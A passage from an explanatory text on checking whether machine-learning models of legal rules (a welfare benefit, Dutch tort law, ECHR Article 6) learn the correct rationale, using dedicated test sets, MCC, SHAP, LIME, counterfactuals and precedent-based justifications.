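| 2,400 ordinary cases | 98.97% | 72.39% | 52.14% | 50.05% |
| 2,400 single-failure cases | 96.13% | 90.51% | 86.40% | 85.77% |
| 50,000 ordinary cases | 99.80% | 80.98% | 60.22% | 64.44% |
| 50,000 single-failure cases | 99.64% | 98.53% | 98.51% | 97.17% |

Scores on the dedicated tests should be compared with what a program would score by giving every claimant the same answer. In the age test, 57.5% of the claimants are ineligible, so a program that refused everyone would score 57.5%, higher than the network trained on 2,400 ordinary cases. In the distance test, half the claimants are eligible, and the same network did no better than a program that approved everyone.

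Training on more ordinary cases helped only somewhat. Networks trained on 2,400 single-failure cases did far better on both dedicated tests than networks trained on 50,000 ordinary ones. With the small training set, using single-failure cases lowered accuracy on ordinary cases by almost three points, so an agency that judged suppliers by that accuracy would have preferred the network with the worse rationale. With 50,000 training cases, the drop nearly disappeared.

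Steging and colleagues also reduced the benefit's eligibility conditions to age and distance and removed the noise. Networks then learned both conditions well, even from ordinary cases. This fits Bench-Capon's explanation, since an ineligible claimant can now fail at most two conditions, which leaves a network fewer ways to refuse the claim for the wrong reason. But the problem also became easier in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

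### Reading a dedicated test closely

Even a score of 98.51% on age and sex is less reassuring than it looks. The test used ages in steps of five, which made 40 combinations of age and sex, each repeated 1,000 times with different values for the other facts. It was designed to reveal faults like that of the earlier model, which requires everyone to be 65. That model still scores 97.5%, because it gets only one of the 40 combinations wrong, the 60-year-old woman.

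The plots show that the network trained on 50,000 single-failure cases did better than that, because its answers changed at about 60 for women and 65 for men. The accuracy alone could not have shown this. The test also has no claimants between 55 and 60, because its ages go up in steps of five, so a model that paid women from the age of 56 would pass. A tester who knows the rule can do better with fewer cases by choosing ages 59, 60, 64 and 65 for each sex and reporting each result separately.

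It is also unsafe to test only the conditions that look difficult. *Arguments, Rules and Cases in Law*, by Steging, Renooij and colleagues, describes how other learning programs performed on the same benefit. One that searched for associations between facts had trouble with the distance condition, as the neural networks did. Another, called HeRo, produced readable, highly accurate rules that left out the contributions condition, which had not given neural networks the same trouble. A reader could see the omission in HeRo's rules, but finding the same gap in a network would require a dedicated test on contributions.

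How much the masking matters in practice depends on what real claims look like. Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, call the ordinary data the most realistic because it leaves most of the facts to chance. Bench-Capon, by contrast, thought that a refused claimant probably fails only one or two conditions, and narrowly, because people tend to claim a benefit when they have some chance of getting it. He admitted that this assumes claimants understand the rules. Steging and colleagues also found that SHAP and LIME, two common tools for scoring each input's contribution, could not fully expose the networks' unsound rationale.

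Bench-Capon's view seems more plausible for a benefit people have to apply for, because few 30-year-olds claim a pension supplement. If he is right, a network that learned from real files would have a better rationale than his first networks, and its measured accuracy would be more informative. An agency whose files record every ground for refusal can check whether he is right about its claimants by counting how many conditions each refused claimant failed.

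### Writing down a law with exceptions

The hospital-visit benefit has no exceptions, so Steging and colleagues turned to Dutch tort law, which determines when someone must pay for damage they caused. Articles 6:162 and 6:163 of the Dutch civil code fit into five conditions, all of which must hold:

| Condition | Met when |
|---|---|
| Causation | The act caused the damage |
| Imputability | The person was at fault, or is answerable under the law, or is answerable according to common opinion |
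| Unlawfulness | The act broke an unwritten rule of proper social conduct, or broke a statutory duty without justification, or violated a right without justification |
| Damage | Someone suffered damage |
| Purpose | The act did not break a statutory duty that was meant to prevent some other kind of damage |

The table uses ten yes-or-no facts, such as "the act violated a right" and "there was a ground of justification". Ten such facts allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different cases, and the person has to pay in 112 of them. (The papers label the formulas for imputability and unlawfulness the wrong way round. The statute's wording and the number of cases in each test set show which is which.)

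Building a dedicated test takes more care here than with the benefit, because breaking a statutory duty affects both unlawfulness and purpose. If the tester varied that fact freely while testing unlawfulness, the purpose condition might fail too. The unlawfulness test therefore excludes the combinations that fail the purpose condition and has 168 cases. The imputability test has 128.

Networks trained on 5,000 cases, which included nearly every possible case, made few or no errors. A real agency rarely has files on every possible combination of facts, and if it did, Steging and colleagues note, it could look up the answer in a table. So they also trained networks on only 500 cases, which covered about 35% of the possibilities. These networks still scored between 98.2% and 99.0% on ordinary test cases, half of which required payment.

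### When 91% is a poor score

The same networks scored between 91.2% and 94.4% on the imputability test. But the correct answer is "must pay" in 112 of the 128 cases, so a program that always answered "must pay" would score 87.5%. Only the 16 cases in which the person is not answerable distinguish a model that has learned imputability from one that ignores it.

Steging and colleagues report that the three-layer network's average output on those 16 cases was 0.875, when it should have been 0. They conclude that the network wrongly imputed the act in 87.5% of the cases and largely ignored the concept.

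This figure does not fit the accuracies. If the network got 14 of the 16 cases wrong and all the others right, it would score 114 out of 128, or 89.1%. The reported accuracy for the three-layer network is 91.45%, which means about 11 errors. The output is a number between 0 and 1, but outputs that were high yet still on the correct side of one half cannot explain the gap either. Even with 11 outputs at 1 and the other five just under one half, the average would be about 0.84.

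The unlawfulness figures have a similar problem. An accuracy of 92.96% on 168 cases means about 12 errors. Since the reported output for unlawful acts is 1, those errors must all be among the 56 lawful acts. The average output for lawful acts should then be at least 0.1, but the reported value is 0.018. Either the outputs or the accuracies are wrong, and which one cannot be determined from the papers.

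The accuracies alone still support a weaker version of the conclusion. Depending on the number of layers, the networks wrongly imputed the act in about 45% to 70% of the 16 cases. That is a serious fault, though "largely ignored" overstates the fault in the best networks.

The likely cause is the masking that Bench-Capon found. Of the 912 cases in which nobody has to pay, only 16 fail on imputability alone. A training set of 500 contains 250 cases without a duty to pay, of which on average only four or five fail on imputability alone. About 15 fail on unlawfulness alone, and the networks learned that condition better. Ordinary testing is also poor at detecting the problem, because a model that ignored imputability completely and got everything else right would score 99.1% on the ordinary test, slightly more than any of the real networks trained on 500 cases.

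One defence against flattering percentages is the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC. It compares correct and incorrect answers on both sides:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and TN are the numbers of correct yes and no answers, and FP and FN are the numbers of wrong yes and no answers. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that does no better than guessing scores 0. On the imputability test, a network that gets all 112 yes cases and five of the 16 no cases right has an accuracy of 91.4% but an MCC of only 0.53.

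The difference also matters for real judgments. *Taking the Law More Seriously by Investigating Design Choices in Machine Learning* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2023) used a database of 14,910 cases from the European Court of Human Rights, and the court found a violation in 81.55% of them. A program that always answered "violation" would be 81.55% accurate but have an MCC of 0.

### The right to a fair trial

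Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights is much harder to write down than a benefit rule. Steging and colleagues used a model of it that other researchers had built with the help of legal experts. The model is an Abstract Dialectical Framework, a hierarchy in which the answer to each question depends on the answers below it. The verdict is at the top, and the court finds a violation only if all five issues taken from the legislation are true. Fourteen intermediate factors are below the issues, and 32 base-level factors, each a yes-or-no question about the facts, are at the bottom.

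The researchers generated 5,000 artificial cases from this hierarchy, half of them violations, and trained a network on the 32 factors and the verdict. They then built a dedicated test set for each issue by making the other four true and setting that issue's factors at random. For tailored training, they generated another 5,000 cases in which every case without a violation failed on exactly one issue. This is Bench-Capon's single-failure recipe again. The scores are MCCs multiplied by 100 and averaged over 100 runs:

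| Test set | After ordinary training | After tailored training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cases | 99.49 | 99.90 |
| Issue 1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Issue 2 | 99.80 | 100.0 |
| Issue 3 | 93.09 | 98.34 |
| Issue 4 | 99.99 | 100.0 |
| Issue 5 | 94.94 | 99.08 |

Issue 1 depends on a single factor, and issues 2 and 4 each require three things to all be true. The network learned these three issues almost perfectly from ordinary data. It had more trouble with issues 3 and 5, which have a more complicated structure. Tailored training removed about three-quarters of the shortfall on issue 3 and about four-fifths on issue 5. This training also slightly improved the score on ordinary cases, whereas it had lowered accuracy in the benefit experiment.

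The effect is much smaller than for the benefit because there was less to repair. A score of 93 is far above the chance-level performance on distance. Article 6 is a more complex area of law than the hospital-visit benefit, but in this form it is easier for a network, because it has no numerical thresholds or noise and the network receives exactly the 32 facts that matter.

### Small, inconsistent and incomplete data

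Court files are messier than this, so Steging and colleagues damaged the training data in three ways, one at a time. They kept the test sets clean, which is fairly realistic because an expert can write complete and consistent test cases even if the files are incomplete or inconsistent.

They trained networks on sets of 10 to 40,000 cases. More data improved the overall score and the score on each issue. Tailored data beat ordinary data at every size, most of all when the training set was small. This is useful for the many areas of law with few decided cases, provided someone can generate the tailored ones.

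**Inconsistency.** They flipped a share of the facts from yes to no or the reverse and left the verdicts alone, so that some cases no longer followed from the rule. Both kinds of network got worse. The tailored network kept its advantage on ordinary cases until about 30% of the facts were wrong, and on most of the issue tests until about 40%. Near 50% neither network had learned anything useful. (The paper gives the size of these training sets as 50,000 in one place and 5,000 in another.)

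To simulate missing facts, they replaced a share of the facts with 0.5, halfway between no and yes. Both networks again got worse, and the tailored one performed better at every level until all the facts were missing.

The results on inconsistency are the hardest to apply to real courts. Random errors go in different directions, so they partly cancel out over thousands of cases. As Steging and colleagues note, real inconsistency often comes from a change in how courts read the law. The older cases then all depart from current law in the same direction, and a network trained on twenty years of such files could learn the abandoned rule quite well. The researchers suggest flipping verdicts, or groups of related facts, as more realistic variations. Until someone tests these, an agency whose rules have changed should not take comfort in the 30% figure. The results on missing facts have a similar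 weakness, because the experiment removed facts regardless of their importance, while in practice the missing facts would mostly be irrelevant.

### When the law leaves the answer open

The wording of an open-textured term does not settle how it applies to new facts. The Dutch statute has several such terms, including "proper social conduct" and "common opinion". The formula treats each as a fact. Someone decides whether the act broke an unwritten rule of proper conduct and enters yes or no as an input to the model.

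A test built on that formula can show whether a model combines the findings correctly, but not whether the findings themselves are right, which the parties to a lawsuit may well be disputing. A test built on the 32 factors for Article 6 has the same limit. Extracting those factors from real judgments requires legal experts to annotate each case by hand, so Steging and colleagues generated artificial cases instead. Bench-Capon also acknowledged that his benefit looks open-textured only to someone who does not know the six conditions.

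Writing the law as a formula involves legal choices, even where the task looks mechanical. In the English translation that Steging and colleagues reproduce, a ground of justification can excuse the violation of a right, a statutory duty, or an unwritten rule of proper conduct. In their formula, it excuses only violations of rights and statutory duties. There may be a good doctrinal reason for this, since justified conduct arguably does not break a rule of proper conduct in the first place. But 42 of the 112 cases in which the formula requires payment depend on this choice. A model that followed the literal text would fail those test cases, and the tester would report an unsound rationale.

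The purpose condition has an odder consequence. Someone who violates another person's property rights without justification has to pay if the remaining conditions hold. But under the formula, they no longer have to pay if the same act also broke a statute meant to prevent some other kind of damage. It is hard to believe that breaking an additional law should remove the duty to pay. A more natural reading would apply the purpose requirement to each broken rule separately, which would change the answer in 35 of the 1,024 cases.

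None of this affects the experiments' findings about networks, because the formula generated both the training and test cases. It would matter a great deal in a real evaluation. If an expert writes the rule down wrongly, a model given tailored training will learn the mistake, and the dedicated test will count it as correct. A second lawyer should check the written rule against the statute and some decided cases before anyone uses it to test a model.

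*Engineering the Law-Machine Learning Translation Problem* (2025) treats turning a legal duty into something measurable as legal work. It proposes a five-stage process, illustrated with anti-money-laundering rules, in which legal reasoning guides how developers do this and which measures they use to evaluate the model. Technical experts are responsible for feasibility, performance and interpreting the numbers correctly. Under this division of labour, a programmer should not decide whether a justification excuses a breach of proper conduct.

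Where lawyers disagree about the rule, the tester can write down both readings and find the cases on which they differ. For the hospital-visit benefit, a claimant with exactly £3,000 qualifies under Bench-Capon's wording but not under the later formula. Running this case shows which reading the model follows but not which is right, so the tester should report the result to whoever has the authority to decide, without counting it as a pass or a failure.

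Lawyers may also agree about the effect of a fact without agreeing about the outcome of a case. They might be unable to say whether an act was improper but still agree that adding a ground of justification should never make the person more likely to pay damages. A tester can check this by submitting the case with and without the justification. This test covers much less than a full statement of the rule, but nobody has to settle what "proper" means to use it.

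### Why train a network if the rule is already known?

The method works best where experts can state the whole rule, but those are also the cases where using a network is hardest to justify. Steging and colleagues concede that the hierarchy they used to generate the Article 6 cases would beat their networks on performance, rationale and explainability. For a benefit with six clear conditions, an agency should program the rule rather than train a network.

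Bench-Capon also saw this difficulty. Neural networks were appealing because nobody had to analyse the law first, but someone who did not know the rule would have seen a network that was 99% accurate and considered four sensible conditions, and would have had no reason to look for more. Preparing the tailored training data also required knowing the rule. Bench-Capon observed that once experts have to supply this knowledge, the work starts to resemble building a conventional rule-based system.

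The test is still useful in some situations. An agency may have bought or inherited a model and need to know whether it follows a rule that the agency can state clearly. Or the experts may know only part of the rule. If a system also assesses whether someone's living costs are "reasonable", they can test whether it applies the age limit and ignores nationality, and use other methods to examine how it assesses living costs. The test result then covers only the parts of the rule they wrote down.

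Experts may also find it easier to explain a mistake than to state a rule in advance. In one of the earlier projects on the hospital-visit benefit, a program learned rules from the cases, and an expert explained why particular claimants it had misclassified should have failed. After six such explanations, the program's rules were highly accurate, and their only flaw was a slightly wrong distance threshold. The expert still had to know the law but could supply that knowledge one case at a time. But this approach depends on finding the misclassified cases, and ordinary data may contain very few.

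### What artificial cases leave out

The researchers used only artificial cases in these experiments so that they could compare the networks with a known rule. This also removed most of the difficulties of real files. Every label in the clean data followed from the formula, whereas real case law contains wrong decisions and changes over time. The networks also received the relevant facts as numbers and did not have to find them in pages of text, as a court's system usually does.

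Steging and colleagues trained four common types of text model on real judgments about Article 6. The models predicted between 72% and 78% of outcomes correctly on data with equal numbers of violations and non-violations, while the networks were almost perfect on artificial Article 6 cases. The text models may have missed the facts or combined them wrongly, or some of the real decisions may not follow the rule. A dedicated test made of yes-or-no factors cannot distinguish between these explanations, because a text model does not take such factors as input. Someone would have to write a full description of the facts for every test case, and the wording could then influence the answer.

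These limits weaken the negative finding less than the positive one. One clear example is enough to show that a model with 99% accuracy can ignore a legal condition, and the cause, ineligible cases that fail several conditions at once, could arise in any set of real files. It is less certain that tailored training would fix the fault outside the laboratory. The researchers could generate thousands of cases that failed exactly one condition, each with a label that was correct by construction. A benefits agency with structured files could do much the same from its own statute. A court would have to find or write such cases, and if they involved open-textured terms, it would have to decide them before labelling them.

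## Explaining a single decision from outside

A dedicated test set shows how a model treats one condition across many cases, but a claimant who was refused wants to know about her own case. Three kinds of method explain a single output without reading the model's weights. Feature attribution scores how much each fact contributed to the output. A counterfactual explanation states what change in the facts would have changed the outcome. A justification by precedent cites similar past cases. The counterfactual is usually the most useful to a claimant because she can compare it with the statute. Attributions are better for discovering that a model relies on facts it should ignore. Precedents can make a decision look well founded regardless of what produced it.

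### SHAP and the Shapley value

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which takes the difference between the model's output for a case and its average output, and divides that difference among the facts of the case. It uses a formula from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its players.

The calculation starts from the average output, as if nobody knew anything about the claimant. It then reveals her facts one at a time and records how far each one moves the expected output. The size of each move can depend on which facts are already known, so SHAP averages over every possible order. The result for fact i is its Shapley value:

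φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (|F| − |S| − 1)! ÷ |F|!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

F is the set of all facts, and the sum runs over every set S of facts that leaves out i. v(S) is the model's expected output when only the facts in S are known. The factorial fraction is the share of orderings of the facts in which exactly those in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee prove that only one way of dividing the difference among the facts has three properties: the scores add up to the model's output, a missing fact scores zero, and a fact's score never falls when the model changes so that the fact contributes at least as much as before. These are sensible rules for a fair division, but meeting them doesn't show that the model applies the right legal threshold.

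The distance condition of the hospital-visit benefit shows why this matters. Suppose all claimants meet the other five conditions, in-patients and out-patients are equally common, and distances are spread evenly from 0 to 100 miles. A model that applies the correct 50-mile rule approves half of the claimants, so its average output is 0.5. It approves a woman who lives 20 miles from the hospital where her husband is an in-patient, so her output is 1. That is 0.5 above the average, and this difference is to be shared between two facts, her distance from the hospital and her husband's status as an in-patient.

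If the calculation reveals the patient type first, the expected output stays at 0.5, because half of all distances are under 50 miles. Revealing her distance then raises it to 1. If the calculation reveals the distance first, the expected output also stays at 0.5, because the patient could be of either type. Revealing the patient type then raises it to 1.

A faulty model that puts the limit at 30 miles for both types of patient also approves half of all claimants, including this woman. But only 30% of distances are under 30 miles, so learning that her husband is an in-patient lowers the expected output to 0.3.

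| Model | Order | Patient type adds | Distance adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 50 miles | Type first | 0 | 0.5 |
| | Distance first | 0.5 | 0 |
| | **Shapley value** | **0.25** | **0.25** |
| Faulty, 30 miles | Type first | −0.2 | 0.7 |
| | Distance first | 0.5 | 0 |
| | **Shapley value** | **0.15** | **0.35** |

Both explanations are accurate, and both show the two facts counting in her favour, but neither gives the threshold. Someone who knew the form of the rule and the spread of distances could work out the 30-mile limit from the 0.15 score, but would have little need for SHAP. Different rules can also produce identical scores. A model that approves in-patients' spouses who live between 10 and 60 miles away, and out-patients' spouses at all other distances, would wrongly refuse this woman if she lived five miles away. Yet each fact scores 0.25 for her under that model, as it does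 under the correct one.

The scores can mislead a claimant even when the model is sound. The benefit requires four paid contribution years out of five. If each year is equally likely to be paid or unpaid, a model that applies this condition correctly gives a claimant with one missed year a score of −0.16 for that year and +0.24 for each paid year. The missed year did her no legal harm, but the negative score might lead her to spend time disputing her contribution record.

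Computing the scores is also hard. With 64 inputs, there are about 18 quintillion sets of facts to consider. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that the exact calculation is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the number of inputs grows. Practical versions use samples and often assume that the facts are independent. They may therefore run the model on people who could not exist, such as a ten-year-old with five paid contribution years, and the model's outputs for them affect the real claimant's scores.

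### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, took a different route with LIME, which imitates the model in the neighbourhood of one case. The program makes thousands of altered copies of the case; for a text, it deletes words at random. It runs the model on each copy and fits a simple weighted sum of a few facts to the answers. The weights in that sum are the explanation. The fitting keeps this total small:

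Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

Here z is an altered copy, f is the model, g is the simple imitation, and π(z) is larger for copies closer to the original. Lundberg and Lee later showed that one choice of π makes this procedure produce Shapley values, though LIME's usual choice does not.

The imitation only has to be accurate near the case in question, but Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a weighted sum may fail even there if the model is complicated enough, as it is with the distance condition. Suppose LIME explains the approval of the woman who lives 20 miles away, using copies with distances between 10 and 30 miles. Within that range the outcome depends only on the patient type, so distance gets no weight, and the 30-mile model gets the same explanation as the correct one. If LIME instead draws copies evenly from the whole range and weights them equally, neither distance nor patient type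 gets any weight, because neither predicts the outcome on its own. The explanation therefore depends on a setting that the claimant never sees. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies sampling as another source of uncertainty, since a different draw of copies can lead to a different explanation.

### Plausible scores for an unsound network

Steging and colleagues tried SHAP and LIME on their hospital-visit networks, whose faults they already knew from the dedicated tests. They computed SHAP scores for 500 ordinary test cases and averaged them for each network. They also read 120 individual LIME explanations, which did not contradict the SHAP results.

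SHAP revealed the unsound rationale of the networks trained on 2,400 ordinary cases. Sex and patient type were not among the 20 highest-scoring inputs, and distance scored about the same as the noise attributes. These networks had performed at chance on the distance test.

The charts looked much better for networks trained on 50,000 ordinary cases. Patient type and distance now had high scores, and the noise scored lower than before. Sex still scored low, but that is defensible because it affects so few claims. Yet these networks scored only 64.44% on the distance test, not far above chance, so the charts would have misled anyone who used them to judge whether the networks had learned the rule. As Steging and colleagues put it, "it is also possible to know what is important without knowing why". The networks had learned that patient type and distance matter, but not how to combine them.

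The successful diagnosis also required knowledge of the law. A reader can notice that patient type is missing from a list only if they know it should be there, so someone still has to write down the expected reasoning even when attributions are available.

### Legal experts judge the extracted passages

Explanations of text models usually highlight words or passages. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome*, asked whether such passages make sense to a lawyer. They call the passages "rationales", but in a "rationale check" the word means the learned rule that the check looks for.

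They collected judgments of the European Court of Human Rights up to December 2025 and removed the inadmissible complaints that earlier datasets had labelled as non-violations. That left only 1,573 cases without a violation, which they matched with 1,573 cases with one. They trained Legal-BERT to tell the two apart, and it reached an F1 score of 0.77, where 1 would mean no missed violations and no false alarms.

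Two techniques then extracted passages from the facts. MaRC searches for short, connected passages that preserve the prediction on their own and whose removal weakens it. ISR scores the words with seven methods, including LIME and random scoring, and keeps the selection that changes the output most when blanked out. Some of ISR's scores come from the model's internal attention weights and gradients, so it is not purely an outside method.

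The automatic evaluation used two measures of faithfulness. Sufficiency is high if the model stays confident in its prediction when given only the passages. Comprehensiveness is high if its confidence drops when the passages are removed. Both are scaled against a blank text.

For the human evaluation, one legal expert (Expert A) marked the passages that supported a violation in ten cases, five on the right to a fair trial and five on private and family life. The court had found a violation in all ten. A second expert (Expert B) then read the passages selected by MaRC, ISR and Expert A for each case, 30 sets in all, without the surrounding text. Expert B judged whether each set supported a violation and whether it was enough to infer one.

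| Method | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | Sets that failed both of Expert B's criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scoring | 0.25 | 0.45 | Not judged |
| LIME | 0.31 | 0.46 | Not judged |
| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 | 9 of 10 |
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 | 7 of 10 |

MaRC clearly scored best on both automatic measures, yet most of its sets were useless to a lawyer. Many passages were fragments such as "stated that, based" or pieces of a date. Expert B described ISR's selection from one case, *Malayevy v. Russia*, as "just random words". Expert A chose whole paragraphs or long unbroken stretches that told the story in order. These came to only 3,959 tokens (words or parts of words) across the ten cases, compared with 5,183 for MaRC, so length was not the problem.

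Namazov and colleagues conclude that the model's reasons for predicting violations differ substantially from those of legal experts. If the model did rely on the extracted passages, it is unsound, and the explanation was useful in revealing this. But the extraction techniques may be at fault instead. A text with most of its words blanked out is very different from the judgments the model learned from, so the model's reaction to it may reveal little about how it handles a normal text. The automatic measures also gave conflicting results. In a further test, the researchers removed the highest-scoring words and retrained the model to see how much worse it became. ISR did better than MaRC on this test, and simple attention scores did better than both.

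The study therefore gives better evidence about the explanations than about the model. A judge or applicant could not have used most of these passages, whatever the reason. One person judged only ten cases, because expert annotation cost thousands of euros. Language models were a poor substitute for expert annotators. The best agreement with Expert B was a kappa of 0.40 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), with a confidence interval of 0.05 to 0.71.

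Extracting whole paragraphs would at least avoid the broken snippets. Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues (2021), in *Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization*, trained a model to select paragraphs of the facts and then predict from those alone which articles the applicant would claim the state had violated. The selection step has to be built into the model, so this method cannot explain a system that an agency has already bought. It also does not guarantee that the other paragraphs had no influence, because an earlier layer of the network mixes information between paragraphs before the selection.

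### What attributions are still good for

Attribution can catch some faults with little effort. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a program to sort newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism, and it was 94% accurate on messages not used in training. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave high weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", all words from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. When the researchers removed the headers, the program relied on the names of frequent posters instead.

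Explanations of single decisions have an advantage over dedicated tests because people can recognize a bad reason without first defining the right ones. People could see that something was wrong without writing down what makes a message atheist. Similarly, if a human-rights model relied on the word "represented", a lawyer who saw it at the top of a list would object at once, even though stating the whole law on fair trials would take her months.

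Attributions can also help a tester decide what to test. Steging and colleagues credit SHAP with picking out most of the 12 relevant inputs from among 52 noise attributes. If a relevant fact is missing from an attribution's list of inputs, the tester knows which dedicated test to build next. Attributions are also quick to compute. On a laptop in 2016, LIME took under three seconds to explain a prediction by a model made of 1,000 decision trees.

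This defence is convincing but limited. One prominent irrelevant fact in an explanation is a good reason to distrust a model, but the networks trained on 50,000 cases showed that a list of relevant facts does little to justify trust. Attributions can also be made to mislead, so a supplier's own charts are weak evidence that its model is sound. The defence also applies mostly to developers and agencies, who can examine many explanations and change the model, whereas a claimant has only one explanation and has to decide whether to appeal.

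### Counterfactual explanations

Suppose the 30-mile model refuses the benefit to a woman who lives 40 miles from the hospital where her husband is an in-patient, although the law entitles her to it. SHAP would assign −0.35 to patient type and −0.15 to distance, and she can do little with those numbers. A counterfactual explanation would show that the model would have approved her claim if she lived less than 30 miles away. She would then have the same kind of ground for appeal as the 62-year-old woman had against the age limit of 65.

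*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed explaining an automated decision by naming the facts that produced it and the different values that would have changed it, with everything else the same. For example, an applicant was refused a loan because their income was £30,000, and would have received it with an income of £45,000. Such an explanation should help people understand a decision, contest it, or find out what to change before they apply again. It does not require an account of the system's internal logic. The Court of Justice has since suggested that a national court could accept this kind of explanation for a credit profile.

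The preferred counterfactual is the smallest change that would have made the difference. Finding it means minimising

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the real case, x′ the altered one, f the model and y′ the desired output. The distance d measures how much the facts have changed. The program raises λ until the altered case gets close enough to the desired output. For d, Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the changes after dividing each one by how much that fact typically varies among people, which tends to leave most facts alone. Their program used the same kind of optimiser that trains neural networks, and this normally requires access to the weights. For a benefit with twelve relevant facts, a tester can find the answer by submitting altered claims.

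The choice of distance measure, d, strongly affects the result. Wachter and colleagues trained a network with 941 weights to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. They searched for the changes that would bring each student to the average predicted grade. For a student with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, a simple distance measure produced an absurd grade average of 8.4 and an exam score of 20.6. Adjusting for how much each input varies gave 2.9 and 34.1, which is equally true of the network but, unlike the first result, useful to the student.

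The same experiment shows that a counterfactual reveals little about whether the facts it leaves unchanged affected the decision. The counterfactuals changed the Black students' race to white, which is evidence that the network's predictions for them depended on race, but left the white students' race unchanged, although the same network made their predictions. So a claimant whose counterfactual mentions only her income cannot conclude that her nationality made no difference.

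Giving several counterfactuals reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The woman who lives 40 miles away could also learn that the model would have approved her if her husband had been an out-patient. Like the first counterfactual, this is true of the faulty model but conflicts with the statute, which requires out-patients' spouses to live at least 50 miles away. Wachter and colleagues want people to receive counterfactuals for favourable decisions too. This would show the 30-mile limit even to the approved claimant who lives 20 miles away, whose SHAP scores did not show it. Few people study the explanation of a decision they are happy with, so the agency would have to read these explanations itself.

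Counterfactuals work less well for long texts. Wachter and colleagues warn that in image recognition the smallest change that alters the result is often invisible to people and produces an image slightly unlike any real one. Legal text has a similar problem. For the model whose prediction depended on a square bracket, removing the bracket is a valid counterfactual. This would alert a developer to a serious fault, but it doesn't give the applicant a reason they could dispute.

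### Justification by precedent

Lawyers often defend a decision by comparing it with earlier ones. If an agency paid the benefit to someone with £2,500 in capital, it should also pay an otherwise identical claimant with £1,000, because the difference only makes the claim stronger. *Model- and data-agnostic justifications with A Fortiori Case-Based Argumentation* (Peters, Bex and Prakken, 2023) uses this reasoning to justify the outputs of a black box.

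Their program needs a collection of past cases with known outcomes and, for each fact, the outcome that a higher value favours. It then stages an argument between a proponent and an opponent of the model's output:

1. The proponent cites a past case with the same outcome and as few relevant differences as possible.
2. The opponent points out differences that make the new case weaker, or cites a case with the opposite outcome.
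3. The proponent replies that other facts compensate for the differences, or distinguishes the opponent's case.
4. The argument continues until the opponent has no moves left, and the user sees it as a diagram.

In their example, a telephone company's model predicts that a customer called Charlie will stay. The proponent cites Alice, who stayed. The opponent objects that Alice had received a gift and Charlie had not, and the proponent answers that Charlie's attendance at a company event makes up for this. The opponent then cites Bob, who left, and the proponent replies that Bob, unlike Charlie, had an expensive subscription.

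A claimant or her lawyer could dispute an argument like this without knowing anything about machine learning. They could say that the cited case differs from hers or that the supposed compensation is irrelevant. The second objection will often be good, because the rules let the proponent assert that differences do not matter without naming any compensating fact.

The justification shows the assumptions under which someone could defend the output, but it is not faithful. Peters and colleagues acknowledge that justifications of this kind "do not explain the actual behaviour of the model". The method does not examine the model's internals, and it will construct a justification for a mistake as readily as for a correct answer.

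The source of the precedents affects how easily a claimant can spot such a mistake. The model that requires everyone to be 65 refuses a woman of 62. If the precedents are correct human decisions, they may include a woman of 61 who received the benefit, and the opponent can cite her case. But agencies do not always have the original data. At the Netherlands National Police, where Peters and colleagues worked on this problem, privacy rules kept some labelled data from the staff who used the model. They therefore also tested a version that uses the model's own earlier outputs as precedents. In that version, the model's wrongful refusals of other women in their early sixties serve as precedents for refusing this one. Peters and colleagues see an advantage in staying closer to the model, and a suspicious lawyer could learn something from a run of such refusals, but to most claimants they would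 look like settled practice.

The method also assumes that each fact always favours the same outcome. This holds for capital but not for distance, whose effect reverses with the type of patient. Peters and colleagues give blood pressure as a similar example, since both very high and very low values can indicate illness. They plan to allow for such effects.

Cases in real collections also contradict each other. In a sample of 6,000 people from the COMPAS data on reoffending, about 21% of the cases were responsible for contradictions in which a stronger case had the opposite outcome. Peters and colleagues dealt with this by preferring precedents that many other cases support. One of their measures of a precedent's authority divides the number of cases that agree with it by the total number that agree or disagree. Using this measure reduced the number of times a precedent forced the wrong outcome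 in the COMPAS sample from 492,176 to zero. The resulting arguments are tidier, but the researchers have yet to test whether people find them helpful.

A judge who has to give reasons might find such an argument easier to use than a list of scores, because it has the form of legal reasoning. But when the precedents are human decisions, the argument depends only on the facts, the past cases and the model's output, so it would be the same for a model that reached that output using the length of the file.

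## Testing language models and the reasons they write

A tester can raise the age in Bench-Capon's hospital-visit network from 62 to 65 without changing the other 63 inputs. But a language model receives the case as prose, in which the facts depend on each other. To turn an in-patient into an out-patient, the tester also has to remove his ward, his admission date and his wife's complaint about visiting hours. If the model's answer then changes, the tester doesn't know whether the type of patient or the wording caused the change.

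A language model's training documents may include the test case and its outcome, so a correct answer can come from memory. The model also writes reasons for its answer, which look like the rationale that a tester would otherwise have to infer. Rationale checks still work on text if the tester controls for wording and memory. The written reasons help a tester decide what to check, but they are a poor substitute for these checks.

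### Separating the condition from the wording

The simplest control is to reword a claim without changing any relevant fact and see how often the answer changes. Suppose a tester writes ten versions of a claim with an in-patient and ten with an out-patient. If the answers vary as much among the in-patient versions as between the two groups, the tester can't conclude that patient type affects the answer. The tester should also submit each version several times, because a language model usually chooses its words partly at random and can answer the same text differently.

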